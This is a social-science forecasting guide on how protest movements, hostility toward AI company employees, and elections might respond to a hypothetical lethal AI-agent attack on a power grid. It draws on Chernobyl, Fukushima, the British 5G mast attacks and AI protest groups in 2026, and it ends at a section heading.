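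Walsh took a middle position. *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster* (Neal, 1983) cites his advice to treat discontent as a variable, whereas resource mobilization theorists had tended to take it for granted. *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting* (Williams and Payne, 1985) quotes the other half of his argument, that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available".

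Even near the Three Mile Island reactor, most people who opposed restarting the plant did not join an activist group. *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983) reports a survey of residents in which only 5% were undecided about the restart, but 87% of those who opposed it had joined no group. More than a quarter of these non-members said they didn't know of any active group, which was the most common reason. Those who did join were more likely to have been liberal, politically active and opposed to nuclear power before the accident.

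A disaster can also draw in people whom organizers would not otherwise have reached. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared four protest groups that formed after the Three Mile Island accident and found two paths into activism. In two of the communities, recruits were less likely to join through established social networks.

Protest is less common than famous protests make it seem. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist Doug McAdam describes a study of 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects with serious environmental risks. Only one community produced a protest movement, and it held 24 of the 28 protests in the study. Nearly a third of the communities came to welcome the project. None had suffered a disaster, so the figures measure how often worry alone leads to protest.

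Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, reviews research and concludes that threats drive protest, but mostly where people already have organizations and experience. In 2006, a bill in Congress to criminalize undocumented immigrants brought out huge crowds in hundreds of American cities and towns. A comparison of four Californian cities found that protest lasted much longer where there were already many activist groups.

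### Chernobyl in four countries

Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used Chernobyl to test these explanations. If a sudden grievance is enough to cause protest, neighboring countries that experienced the same accident should have reacted similarly. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests and participants in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper per country, and compared four-month periods before and after the explosion.

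| Country | Protests after Chernobyl | Participants | Decision in dispute | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Surge | Largest increase | A plant at Wackersdorf to reprocess nuclear fuel | Pressed ahead |
| Switzerland | Small rise | Substantial increase | A power station at Kaiseraugst | Postponed it in October 1986 |
| France | Small rise | No significant increase | None that divided the major parties | Kept its nuclear program |
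| Netherlands | No change | No change | Sites for two new power stations | Postponed the decision before an election |

The West German movement was already mobilizing before Chernobyl. Its campaign against the Wackersdorf plant had been growing since 1985, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the accident. Protesters also had powerful allies. The Social Democrats already opposed the plant, and after the accident they voted to phase out nuclear power within ten years. Some members of the governing parties expressed doubts too, but the federal and Bavarian governments wanted to finish the plant, which gave protesters a specific target and a reason to act quickly.

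West Germany's federal system also helped them. The national government said there was no acute danger to health, but several state and local governments banned fresh vegetables and closed playgrounds. In France, the authorities claimed the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party contradicted them.

The Dutch movement had been weak since 1981, when it failed to close the country's two existing reactors. The choice of sites for new ones might have revived it, but the government postponed the decision and ordered new safety studies, which left protesters with nothing urgent to stop. The Swiss government's postponement had a similar effect, although some mass demonstrations had already taken place.

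Radiation is a possible rival explanation. West Germany and Switzerland, where participation rose, received higher average doses over the following year than France and the Netherlands, where it didn't. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that fallout varied enormously from place to place and that nobody could measure it reliably in the first weeks. This is fair, but people could still react to local warnings. The comparison between West Germany and Switzerland is more convincing, since their protests differed despite similar doses. Four countries are too few to show how much the campaign, the divided parties and the pending decision each contributed.

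Counts based on a national newspaper miss many small local protests, and they could exaggerate a surge if editors report more of these protests when nuclear power is already in the news. Koopmans and Duyvendak checked their counts against other sources and found that the newspapers covered nearly all the important protests. For crowd sizes, they always used the highest estimate in the article, usually the organizers'. The totals are therefore too high, but they can still be compared across countries if organizers everywhere exaggerate by about the same amount.

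Over the whole period, protest was highest where the movement had partly succeeded. West Germany had 26,000 participants per million inhabitants and Switzerland 24,000, compared with 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. French activists had lost almost everything and given up. Dutch activists had already blocked new reactors and found it hard to rally people for the harder task of closing the old ones. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) similarly concluded that protest is most common in political systems that are neither very open nor very closed.

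### The groups at the end of 2026

The groups that protest AI have different goals and don't form a single movement. Some want to prevent human extinction, while others want to keep a building out of their town or protect their jobs and children.

| Group | Aim | Size or money | Main tactics | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause the most powerful AI | About 1,000 at a November 2026 rally | Legal marches, lobbying | 60 British parliamentarians signed a 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge |
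| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Small | Blocking office entrances | Publicity and arrests |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Paid staff, no mass membership | Briefing legislators | More than 100 British parliamentarians backed its campaign by December 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | A 2021 cryptocurrency gift, then worth about $665 million | Open letters, lobbying | Over 30,000 signatures on a 2023 call for a pause, but no major developer paused |
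| Data center opponents | Blocking or limiting local projects | 142 groups in 24 states by early 2025 | Hearings, rallies, lawsuits | $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed by early 2025 |
| Unions | Control over AI at work | About 225,000 members in National Nurses United alone | Strikes, contract talks | Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023 |
| Parents' groups | Protecting children from chatbots | A few bereaved families, with help from charities | Lawsuits, testimony | A 2025 California law on companion chatbots |
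| Religious groups | Protecting human dignity and work | Millions of members, few of them active on AI | Statements, letters | Mostly statements |

The groups that talk most about extinction draw small crowds. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at a technology conference on September 17. PauseAI drew more people to its November 21 rally, which Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put at around 1,000. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report on a London march that weekend, put attendance in the hundreds. These were probably the same event, and if so, the estimates may differ by a factor of two or more. A forecast about crowd size should therefore name the source that will be used to resolve it.

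Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads, joined the group Pull The Plug for another London march on December 5. Hundreds of people came, a turnout no larger than PauseAI's, but an experienced protest organization had taken up the issue without waiting for a disaster.

The broadest American coalition so far formed for a national walkout on October 20. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters at the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters called for a freeze on rapid AI development and asked Congress to regulate it. Irreplaceable's education fund and one of the partners, Public Citizen, are also among the groups suing to stop new models. Some partners may have lent only their names, so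 a long list doesn't guarantee a large turnout. Williams and Payne warn that movements with broad, inclusive aims tend to grow and shrink quickly, and "freeze AI" is a broad aim.

Data center opponents have the best record of results. The figures in the table come from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, and some of the delays may have had other causes. The movement has grown since then. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes how New York passed a statewide moratorium on new data centers and how opponents won in both Republican and Democratic areas. *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (Messersmith-Glavin, 2026) describes anarchists, Indigenous organizers and disappointed Trump supporters on the same side. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that climate groups have joined these local fights as national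 climate policy has stalled.

Citizen groups can form quickly because they need little money. Neal studied 17 that had formed around disasters or local hazards in the United States. Most ran on very small budgets, relying on volunteers with spare time and on free meeting rooms and copying machines. After an AI disaster, new local groups could appear within weeks, particularly if national organizations gave them advice and materials.

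Unions have the members and the experience to turn out large crowds, but they disagree about data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, because members of construction unions build the facilities. A lethal attack could unite them behind limits on AI agents, which would not threaten construction jobs. It would be less likely to unite them behind a halt to data centers.

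Churches are harder to assess. McAdam notes that black churches were central to the American civil rights movement even though observers had considered them conservative. In Montgomery, Alabama, ministers persuaded their congregations that staying off segregated buses was a Christian duty. People joined the boycott in large numbers from the start, though it took about a year to end the segregation. A religious leader who treated an AI attack as a moral question could reach more people in a weekend than PauseAI has reached since its founding in 2023. But McAdam stresses that most organizations keep doing what they already do, so churches might not take up the issue.

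Parents' groups have the narrowest aims and some of the clearest results. California passed its chatbot law after the suicides of teenagers who had confided in AI systems. These groups would have an obvious role after a disaster that harmed children, but a less obvious one after an attack on a power grid.

Violence by individuals needs no organization, so it requires a separate forecast.

### Jobs and children against extinction

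*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about harms close to everyday life instead of extinction. It contends that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. It also notes that online searches for AI regulation stayed near zero after the best-known warnings about extinction and rose only when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots.

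An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the one in each set most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This meant people had to choose between messages and couldn't rate them all as important. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction was the lowest-ranked theme overall, and only the youngest adults ranked it as high as fourth.

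The test is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but it didn't measure whether they would protest, since nobody had to sign or attend anything. The scores only compare messages with each other, so even the highest-scoring one might mobilize very few people. Focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the result on jobs. People cared about losing work but rarely connected it to political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

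An average can also hide the views of the few people who would protest. If one person in a thousand would march, the preferences of the other 999 are a poor guide to what would motivate that person. A man at PauseAI's London march told Anadolu that he was worried about "existential risk", the theme that came last in the test. Warnings about extinction may be a good way to recruit committed activists even if they do little to win over the public.

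A disaster would probably shrink the gap between extinction and the other themes in the test. Trippenbach and colleagues say a 1983 film about nuclear war succeeded partly because many viewers had lived through the Second World War or knew the pictures of Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, an attack that killed 400 people would make catastrophic AI much easier to imagine. Elmore's argument about preparation also applies, since fewer people would recognize an attack as a sign of something worse if campaigners had spoken only about jobs.

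Still, campaigning on concrete harms is probably better before a disaster, because it brings in organizations such as unions, which can turn out people later. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on an effective altruism forum, also recommends forming alliances in advance with others who support regulating AI, though it calls its evidence weak because it rests on a single case. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that politicians could satisfy the public with something like an age limit on chatbots and do nothing more, which is the main risk of campaigning on concrete harms for people who worry about extinction.

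### Applying the four-country test

A forecaster can apply the Chernobyl comparison to AI by checking whether a place has an active campaign, divided leaders and a pending decision. The table lists rough answers for late 2026.

| Place | Live campaign | Divided leaders | Pending decision | Protest after a lethal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American towns with a disputed data center | Yes | Often | Yes: permits and zoning votes | Very likely |
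| United States as a whole | Yes, but new | Yes: senators disagree even within the Republican Party | Yes: the AI Kill Switch Act and the suit against new models | Likely |
| Britain | Yes, but small | Partly: many parliamentarians want binding rules | Less clear: Labour promised such rules in 2024 | Moderate |
| China | No independent national campaign | Not in public | None that protesters could openly influence | Unlikely |

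These ratings apply to attacks that happen in the place itself or affect it directly. For a distant attack, each rating should be about one level lower.

Data centers are the closest equivalent to Wackersdorf. People can protest outside them, local councils can still refuse permits, and the campaign against them is already running. If AI agents shut down a power grid, opponents who already complain about electricity prices would immediately have a second argument. Some of the largest protests could therefore happen at sites that had nothing to do with the attack. A forecaster should check which permits are due for a decision in the three months after the attack.

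New York could be an exception. If its moratorium is in force when the attack happens, local activists will have won their main demand and may struggle to agree on another, as the Dutch did.

The government's first response may affect the amount of protest as much as the activist groups do. If the president suspended the use of AI agents in power grids two days after the attack and ordered a six-month review, the public might be just as angry, but protesters would have less to demand and the marches could be small. If the president instead defended the industry while members of Congress from both parties called for a halt, conditions would resemble West Germany's in 1986. A forecaster could reasonably halve the estimate of protest after a quick suspension and double it after a public refusal to act, although these factors are only guesses.

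### Why poll numbers aren't protest numbers

Opinion polls are a poor guide to how much people will protest, and treating them as one is the most common mistake in forecasting protest. In 1987, people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable outnumbered those who found it worthwhile by 27 points in the Netherlands, while in France they trailed by 3 points. Yet both countries had similarly little protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak warn researchers against measuring a movement's strength by public sympathy, because sympathy often results from the movement's past successes.

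The gap is just as wide for AI. The San Francisco rally drew two dozen people. A week later, Quinnipiac began the September poll in which 30% of Americans, or about 80 million adults, wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated.

The European figures give a rough idea of what to expect instead. West Germany had 26,000 participants per million inhabitants over 15 years, or about 1,700 a year. At that rate, a country of 340 million people would have about 590,000 attendances a year, or one for every 135 Americans who want to stop. At France's rate, it would have about 200,000. Someone who goes to three marches counts three times, and the totals rely on organizers' estimates, so the number of different people would be lower.

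A reasonable starting range for the year after the lethal grid attack is 200,000 to 600,000 attendances across the United States. The true figure could be higher because the European rates average quiet years with busy ones, or lower because the German movement had a decade of practice and most American AI groups are only a few years old. Crowds in the millions would probably require organizations with national memberships, such as large unions, churches or the Women's March, to make AI their main cause for a while. Americans turned out on that scale for immigrants' rights in 2006 and for the first Women's March in 2017, so a forecaster might give crowds of that size a 10% chance, and a higher one if several of these organizations call for the same march within two weeks of the attack.

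## Hostility toward companies and their employees

After a disaster, a company's employees are much more likely to face insults than violence. The eighth step in a forecast is to estimate how the public would treat people who work in the AI industry. "Hostility" covers four things that differ greatly in frequency, so each needs its own estimate:

- Social stigma: people avoid employees or treat them worse, as when a landlord refuses to rent to them.
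- Harassment: people shout at employees, threaten them or send them abusive messages.
- Sabotage: people damage a company's buildings, vehicles or equipment.
- Violence: people try to injure or kill someone.

Sabotage and violence usually leave police or court records. Stigma rarely does, so researchers have to ask the employees about it.

### Fukushima's plant workers

The most useful survey of stigma after a technological disaster comes from Fukushima. Two to three months after the accident, the psychiatrist Jun Shigemura and colleagues gave questionnaires to all 1,760 full-time employees at two Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plants. Reactors melted down at Daiichi but not at Daini, 12 kilometers to the south, which the tsunami also damaged. Medical Xpress' *Studies examine health consequences of meltdown, damage to Fukushima nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that 1,495 workers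 took part. At Daiichi, 14% had experienced slurs or discrimination, compared with 11% at Daini, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have blamed TEPCO employees regardless of which plant they worked at.

Many of these workers were also victims of the disaster. *Associations between Disaster Exposures, Peritraumatic Distress, and Posttraumatic Stress Responses* (Shigemura, Tanigawa and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the 1,411 questionnaires complete enough to use. Of these respondents, 67% had evacuated their homes, 29% had lost major property and 12.7% reported slurs or discrimination. Those who reported such treatment scored about 10.5 points higher on an 88-point scale of post-traumatic stress. Adjusting for other experiences and for distress during the accident reduced the gap to 4 to 5 points.

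Tanisho, Shigemura and colleagues (2016), in *The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures*, followed 968 of the workers for another year. Slurs in the first months predicted more distress a year later, even among people who had started out equally distressed. The effect was small, and distress had fallen overall. The study may underestimate the effect, because workers who had quit or moved away were not in the follow-up. But workers who were already distressed may have been more likely to notice or remember insults, so the slurs may not have caused all of the difference.

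The questionnaire had a single yes-or-no item for slurs and discrimination, so the 12.7% includes everything from one rude remark to months of abuse. *Doctors* (2012), an Associated Press report carried by R&D World, gives some examples. Residents put signs on workers' doors telling them to leave, landlords turned workers away, and other students taunted their children at school. When workers went back to the evacuated area to collect belongings, former neighbors shoved them and threw bottles. Many TEPCO families hid their connection to the company. These accounts come mainly from two doctors who treated the workers, so they don't establish how common each form of hostility was.

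We can't compare the 12.7% with figures from other nuclear accidents. The review *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* found that only the Fukushima studies had measured slurs as a risk to mental health.

### Executives at Union Carbide and BP

Senior executives face a different kind of hostility, much of it from courts, legislators and strangers. Days after the Bhopal gas leak in 1984, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to the city, where police arrested him. They released him on bail the same day, and he left India and never returned to stand trial. Survivors were still demanding his extradition decades later. An Indian court eventually tried and convicted local managers.

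After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told reporters he wanted his life back. The remark made him a hate figure in the United States, and BP replaced him within months. At a congressional hearing, a Louisiana congressman told the head of BP's American business that in samurai days people would have given him a knife to kill himself. Drivers also boycotted BP gas stations, although independent owners ran most of them and had no part in drilling the well.

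Reporters concentrated on the executives, so these stories are poor evidence of how people treated other employees. They do suggest that leaders attract hostility for what they say after a disaster as well as for what they did before it.

### Attacks on British phone masts

In 2020, people in Britain attacked phone masts and telecom engineers over a false conspiracy theory that 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks, was spreading the coronavirus. The communications regulator, Ofcom (2020), said in April that 5G and the virus were unrelated.

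The counts vary depending on who collected them. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023) gives two figures for attacks on masts from different data sets, and the figure for the longer period is lower. Ofcom relied partly on data that companies volunteered and could not confirm that it was complete. Slashdot's *Dozens More Arson Attacks on UK Phone Masts Over 5G Conspiracy Theory* quotes figures from the magazine *Wired* for the worst weeks. BBC's *Coronavirus* has figures from Openreach, the company that runs much of Britain's broadband network. CWU's *Safety concerns escalate as Covid 19 mobile mast conspiracy theory rumbles on* has a count by the telecom workers' union.

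| Source | Period in 2020 | Incidents | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | February 1 to July 31 | Attacks on masts | 159 |
| Ofcom, other data set | April 1 to November 11 | Attacks on masts | 149 |
| *Wired* | March 30 to early May | Arson attacks on masts | 77 |
| *Wired* | March 30 to early May | Abuse of staff | 180 |
| Openreach | April 1 to about mid-May | Abuse of its engineers | 68 |
| CWU | Spring | Engineers abused or attacked | more than 80 |

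The periods overlap, so a combined total would count many incidents twice. Openreach's figure is the easiest to interpret because it can be compared with the company's 42 incidents in all of 2019. The weekly rate had therefore risen more than tenfold, and Openreach linked 56 of the 68 incidents to 5G.

Serious violence was much rarer. Silicon UK's *Openreach Engineer Stabbed Five Times Amid 5G Violence* reports that the company's chief executive confirmed a stabbing that year. The engineer survived. Silicon UK describes the motive as unclear, so the case should not be counted as an anti-5G attack without further evidence.

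Openreach's engineers worked on fixed broadband lines and had nothing to do with 5G, but people who saw a van or someone working on a cable assumed the work was for 5G. After an AI disaster, people could similarly assume that technicians at a data center storing hospital records worked on AI. Hostility could also follow an event that AI did not cause, such as an ordinary blackout that people blame on AI before engineers find the fault.

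### Violence and threats over AI so far

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man at OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) reports that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a document that called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

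The man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in state court and also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on July 8 a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case. Mental illness and hostility to AI could both have played a part, since the public argument about AI may have influenced his choice of target even if illness made him dangerous.

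Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports that neither Gibson nor his eight-year-old son was hurt, and that the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) describes two less clear-cut incidents. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's home, but it was unclear whether he was the target.

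The 2025 attacks on Tesla showrooms and cars by people angry at its chief executive, Elon Musk, are a useful comparison. *Oregon man pleads guilty in Tesla firebombing that damaged 7 vehicles* (Williams, 2026) reports that a man pleaded guilty to attempted arson at a dealership in Salem, Oregon, almost two years after the attack. Forecasters who count only convictions would therefore miss most of the violence in the year after a disaster.

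Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes unpublished reports that circulated among the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centers. In one, a New York City police bureau warned that AI's progress might help to cause "large-scale protests" and violent extremism within five years. According to a summary by the security news site SOFX, a report from Northern Virginia said that anti-government extremists had already done some planning against data centers.

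These warnings are weak evidence of how much violence to expect, because agencies have reason to report any possible threat and seldom have to say how likely it is. The warnings also discuss lawful protest together with violence. The Miami Herald describes the few violent acts alongside hundreds of groups in 42 states that organize against data centers. A forecaster who treated each new group as a step toward violence would raise the estimate in response to lawful activity, such as attending a zoning hearing.

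Activist groups have a reason to prevent violence, since opponents will blame them for it. After the attack on Altman's home, some people online blamed everyone who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and reporters questioned PauseAI and Stop AI. Stop AI said that in November 2025, before the attack, it had expelled a member who renounced nonviolence and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. An established group can notice and report such a change in a member, but it has no influence over someone who acts alone.

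### Who would be blamed

An attacker who wants to punish "AI" needs a person or place to target, and chief executives are the best-known people in the industry. Nolan suggests that Altman may be a target because he is the most visible of them. The protective order in the San Francisco case covers other AI executives as well as Altman, so the judge seems to have thought they were also in danger.

Ordinary employees are more at risk of stigma from people they meet. TEPCO's workers lived among the people who had lost their homes, and their blue uniforms made them easy to recognize. An AI engineer in San Francisco has no uniform and would probably live far from the victims of a blackout in another state. The engineer might lose friends or receive abusive messages, but few victims would be able to shout at them in the street.

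If AI agents shut down a regional power grid, the public could direct its anger at the local utility's repair crews and call center staff, who would be much closer to the victims than the AI company's employees. The Japanese paper *A scoping review on the mental health of disaster responders* found that municipal employees who dealt with the public after disasters often faced harassment and angry complaints, which worsened their distress. Forecasters who consider only hostility toward AI companies would overlook these workers.

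The public may blame an AI company's safety staff for a disaster even though their job is to prevent one. After the Fukushima accident, many residents saw TEPCO's workers as perpetrators while those workers were risking their health to bring the reactors under control. Foreign newspapers praised the "Fukushima 50" who stayed at the plant, but the Japanese press offered little praise. An AI company's safety researchers would probably be treated better if documents showed that they had warned against releasing the system, and worse if they had approved it.

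Data center workers are at risk because of where they work. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed threatened data centers themselves, while local officials often received vitriol. It cites terrorism scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who suggests that as executives improve their security, grievances will shift toward local officials, who have little protection. The Indianapolis shooting fits this idea, but it happened before the attack on Altman's home, so it can't have been a reaction to tighter security there.

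### Why approval overstates the danger

Many people who approve of violence in a poll or a comment section would never commit it. The New Republic reports that social media users seemed to revel in both April attacks. But posting a comment takes seconds and carries little risk, and people who are horrified may scroll past. Platforms also tend to promote posts that provoke a reaction. If 50,000 people, about 0.02% of American adults, applauded an attack, their comments would look like a mass movement.

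Polls are a better measure of approval, but their results depend on the question. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), 86% of 504 adults said it was unacceptable to assault someone for a political cause they agreed with, and about 7% said it was acceptable. The Harvard Youth Poll (2025) found that 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of several circumstances, including 28% who accepted it when the government violates individual rights. People are more likely to accept at least one reason for violence when a poll gives them several hypothetical ones. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 5% said politicians were ever justified in calling for violence against their enemies.

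The Harvard poll and the research institute PRRI usually draw on panels recruited at random. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* found that very few Americans supported hostile or violent acts by their political allies. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its low figures could partly reflect careless answers. None of these questions mentioned AI, so approval of attacks on AI executives could be higher or lower.

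Even an accurate approval figure would be of little use in estimating how many people might attack. Verasight's 7% would be about 19 million adults, almost none of whom assault anyone for a cause. A forecast that multiplied approval by a fixed rate of violence would depend entirely on that rate, which nobody knows.

### Why a few attackers still matter

About 80 million Americans want to stop AI development. If one in ten million of them became violent, there would be eight attackers, who could kill people and change how a whole industry works. OpenAI confined its staff to their offices over a threat from one man. After several attacks, researchers might keep their employer secret, as TEPCO families did, and companies might stop holding public events. Violence could also weaken the protest movement, since churches and unions would be reluctant to join marches that politicians were linking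 to the attacks.

For violence, the clearest forecast is the chance of at least one attack in a given period. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

The United States had at least two attacks apparently motivated by opposition to AI or data centers between January and early December 2026. At a rate of two a year, the chance of at least one attack in any three months is 39%. That chance would rise to 63% if the lethal grid attack doubled the rate, and to 92% if it raised the rate fivefold. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The attacks also may not be independent, since one can inspire another, and both happened within three days in April.

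The table gives starting estimates for the United States after a grid attack that kills 400 people.

| Hostility | Closest evidence | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Social stigma | 12.7% of Fukushima workers surveyed | 5% to 15% of the developer's employees report slurs or discrimination within three months |
| Harassment | 180 reports from British telecom staff in about five weeks | Hundreds of reports across AI companies and utilities within three months |
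| Sabotage | About 150 attacks on British masts | 10 to 100 incidents within a year |
| Violence | At least two American attacks in 2026 | 65% chance of at least one attempt to injure or kill within three months |

The estimate for sabotage is lower than the British count, even though the United States is much larger, because phone masts are widespread and data centers usually have guards. If there were four attempted attacks in the first year and each had a 5% chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The 5% is a guess, and it should be higher if the early attacks involve guns or several people acting together.

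## Elections, new parties and changes of government policy

The ninth step in a forecast is to estimate how a disaster will affect votes and government policy. Sixteen days after the Fukushima accident began, voters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg put the Greens in a position to lead the state government. But Japanese voters returned the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had built the country's reactors, to power 21 months after the accident.

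| Vote | Time since accident | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, November 1987 | 18 months after Chernobyl | Three questions about nuclear power | 72% to 81% voted against nuclear power |
| Sweden, September 1988 | 29 months after Chernobyl | National parliament | Greens won 5.5% and their first seats |
| Baden-Württemberg, March 2011 | 16 days after Fukushima | State parliament | Greens won 24.2% and the premiership |
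| Italy, June 2011 | 3 months after Fukushima | A question on new reactors | 94% voted against them |
| Japan, December 2012 | 21 months after Fukushima | National parliament | LDP won 27.6% of the party vote and 61% of the seats |

Nuclear power lost heavily when it was the only issue on the ballot, even a year and a half after the accident. Results varied much more in general elections, because voters were also weighing the economy and other issues.

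### Baden-Württemberg and Merkel's reversal

The Greens doubled their share of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, and turnout rose almost 13 points to 66.2%, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*. Together with the Social Democrats, who won 23.1%, they replaced the Christian Democrats, who had led the state for 58 years.

The Martens Centre's *Regional elections in Germany* argues that the CDU premier would have stayed in office without Fukushima. This is plausible given the size of the winning margin and the number of voters who switched parties. The two winning parties finished about 3 points, or 150,000 votes, ahead of the CDU and its ally, the Free Democrats (FDP). An election-day survey cited by OSW (2011), a Polish research institute, estimated that 87,000 CDU voters and 61,000 FDP voters had switched to the Greens. Each switch added two votes to the winners'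 lead, so Fukushima would have decided the election if it had caused about half of them.

But the Greens had polled even higher the previous fall, during protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart. AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011) reports that the Greens still reached 15.4% on the same day in neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate, which had no such dispute. That points to a national cause, although the Greens were already gaining across Germany before the accident.

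Chancellor Angela Merkel of the CDU had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in October 2010. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, she suspended the extension and closed the oldest plants, and by the summer her government had committed to ending nuclear power by 2022. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, used surveys from before and after the accident to estimate how this reversal affected her party. On a scale from −5 (close all plants immediately) to +5 (build more), the average position of supporters of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party fell from 1.46 to −1.34, the largest shift among any party's supporters.

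Meyer and Schoen then estimated that between 9% and 14% of these supporters would have left if they had still seen the party as it looked in 2010. The reversal attracted almost no new supporters, because only about 12% of opposition supporters found it credible in May 2011, compared with 60% of the party's own. The estimates of lost support are rough, because they come from a model of voting intentions and the first survey after the accident included only 92 supporters of the two parties. They could be too low, since the Greens would have campaigned much harder against a government that still defended nuclear power.

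In the 2013 federal election, Merkel's bloc won 41.5% of the vote and the Greens won 8.4%. A forecaster who extrapolated from Baden-Württemberg would have expected the Greens to do much better.

### Fallout and votes in Sweden

A before-and-after comparison of votes can't separate a disaster's effect from the effects of other news. Sweden's Greens, for instance, entered parliament in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, but also after a summer in which dying seals and toxic algae had made the environment a leading issue. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing Swedish municipalities. Rain had brought down far more radioactive cesium in some than in others, for reasons unrelated to politics. After adjusting for views on nuclear power before Chernobyl, Mehic found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens.

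The comparison of more and less contaminated areas of Sweden after Chernobyl is the cleanest evidence that a technological disaster can win votes for a party opposed to the technology. It measures only the effect of living with more contamination, so it would miss any effect that Chernobyl had on all Swedes equally. An equivalent study of an AI attack on a power grid would compare districts that lost power with similar districts that kept it.

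### Italy and Japan

In 1987 Italians voted on the state's power to choose sites for nuclear plants over local objections, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the national utility's part in foreign nuclear projects. None of the three questions asked whether to close the country's reactors, but politicians took the result as a verdict on nuclear power, and Italy shut its last two in 1990.

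Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, planned new nuclear plants. After Fukushima his government suspended the plan, apparently hoping to make a second referendum unnecessary, but the courts let the vote go ahead. The referendum needed more than half of the electorate to take part, and about 55% did. The same ballot had questions on water services and on a law that shielded Berlusconi from trial, so some people probably came to vote against him. The 94% vote against nuclear power overstates how united Italians were, because many supporters of nuclear power stayed at home to keep turnout down.

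In Japan, most people told pollsters in 2012 that they wanted to reduce or end nuclear power. The governing Democratic Party promised to do so by the 2030s, but it fell from 230 seats to 57 in that year's election. Voters blamed it for a weak economy and broken promises, and it had also been in charge during the Fukushima accident. Several other parties competed for the anti-nuclear vote. One of them, the Tomorrow Party, formed less than three weeks before the election and won 9 of 480 seats.

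The LDP's victory is weak evidence that Japanese voters had come to accept nuclear power again. The LDP's share of the party vote was only about a point higher than in its heavy defeat in 2009, but because its opponents were divided, 43% of the vote in the single-member districts gave it 79% of those seats. It had also avoided the issue by promising to decide within three years whether to restart reactors.

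### Independence movements in the Soviet Union

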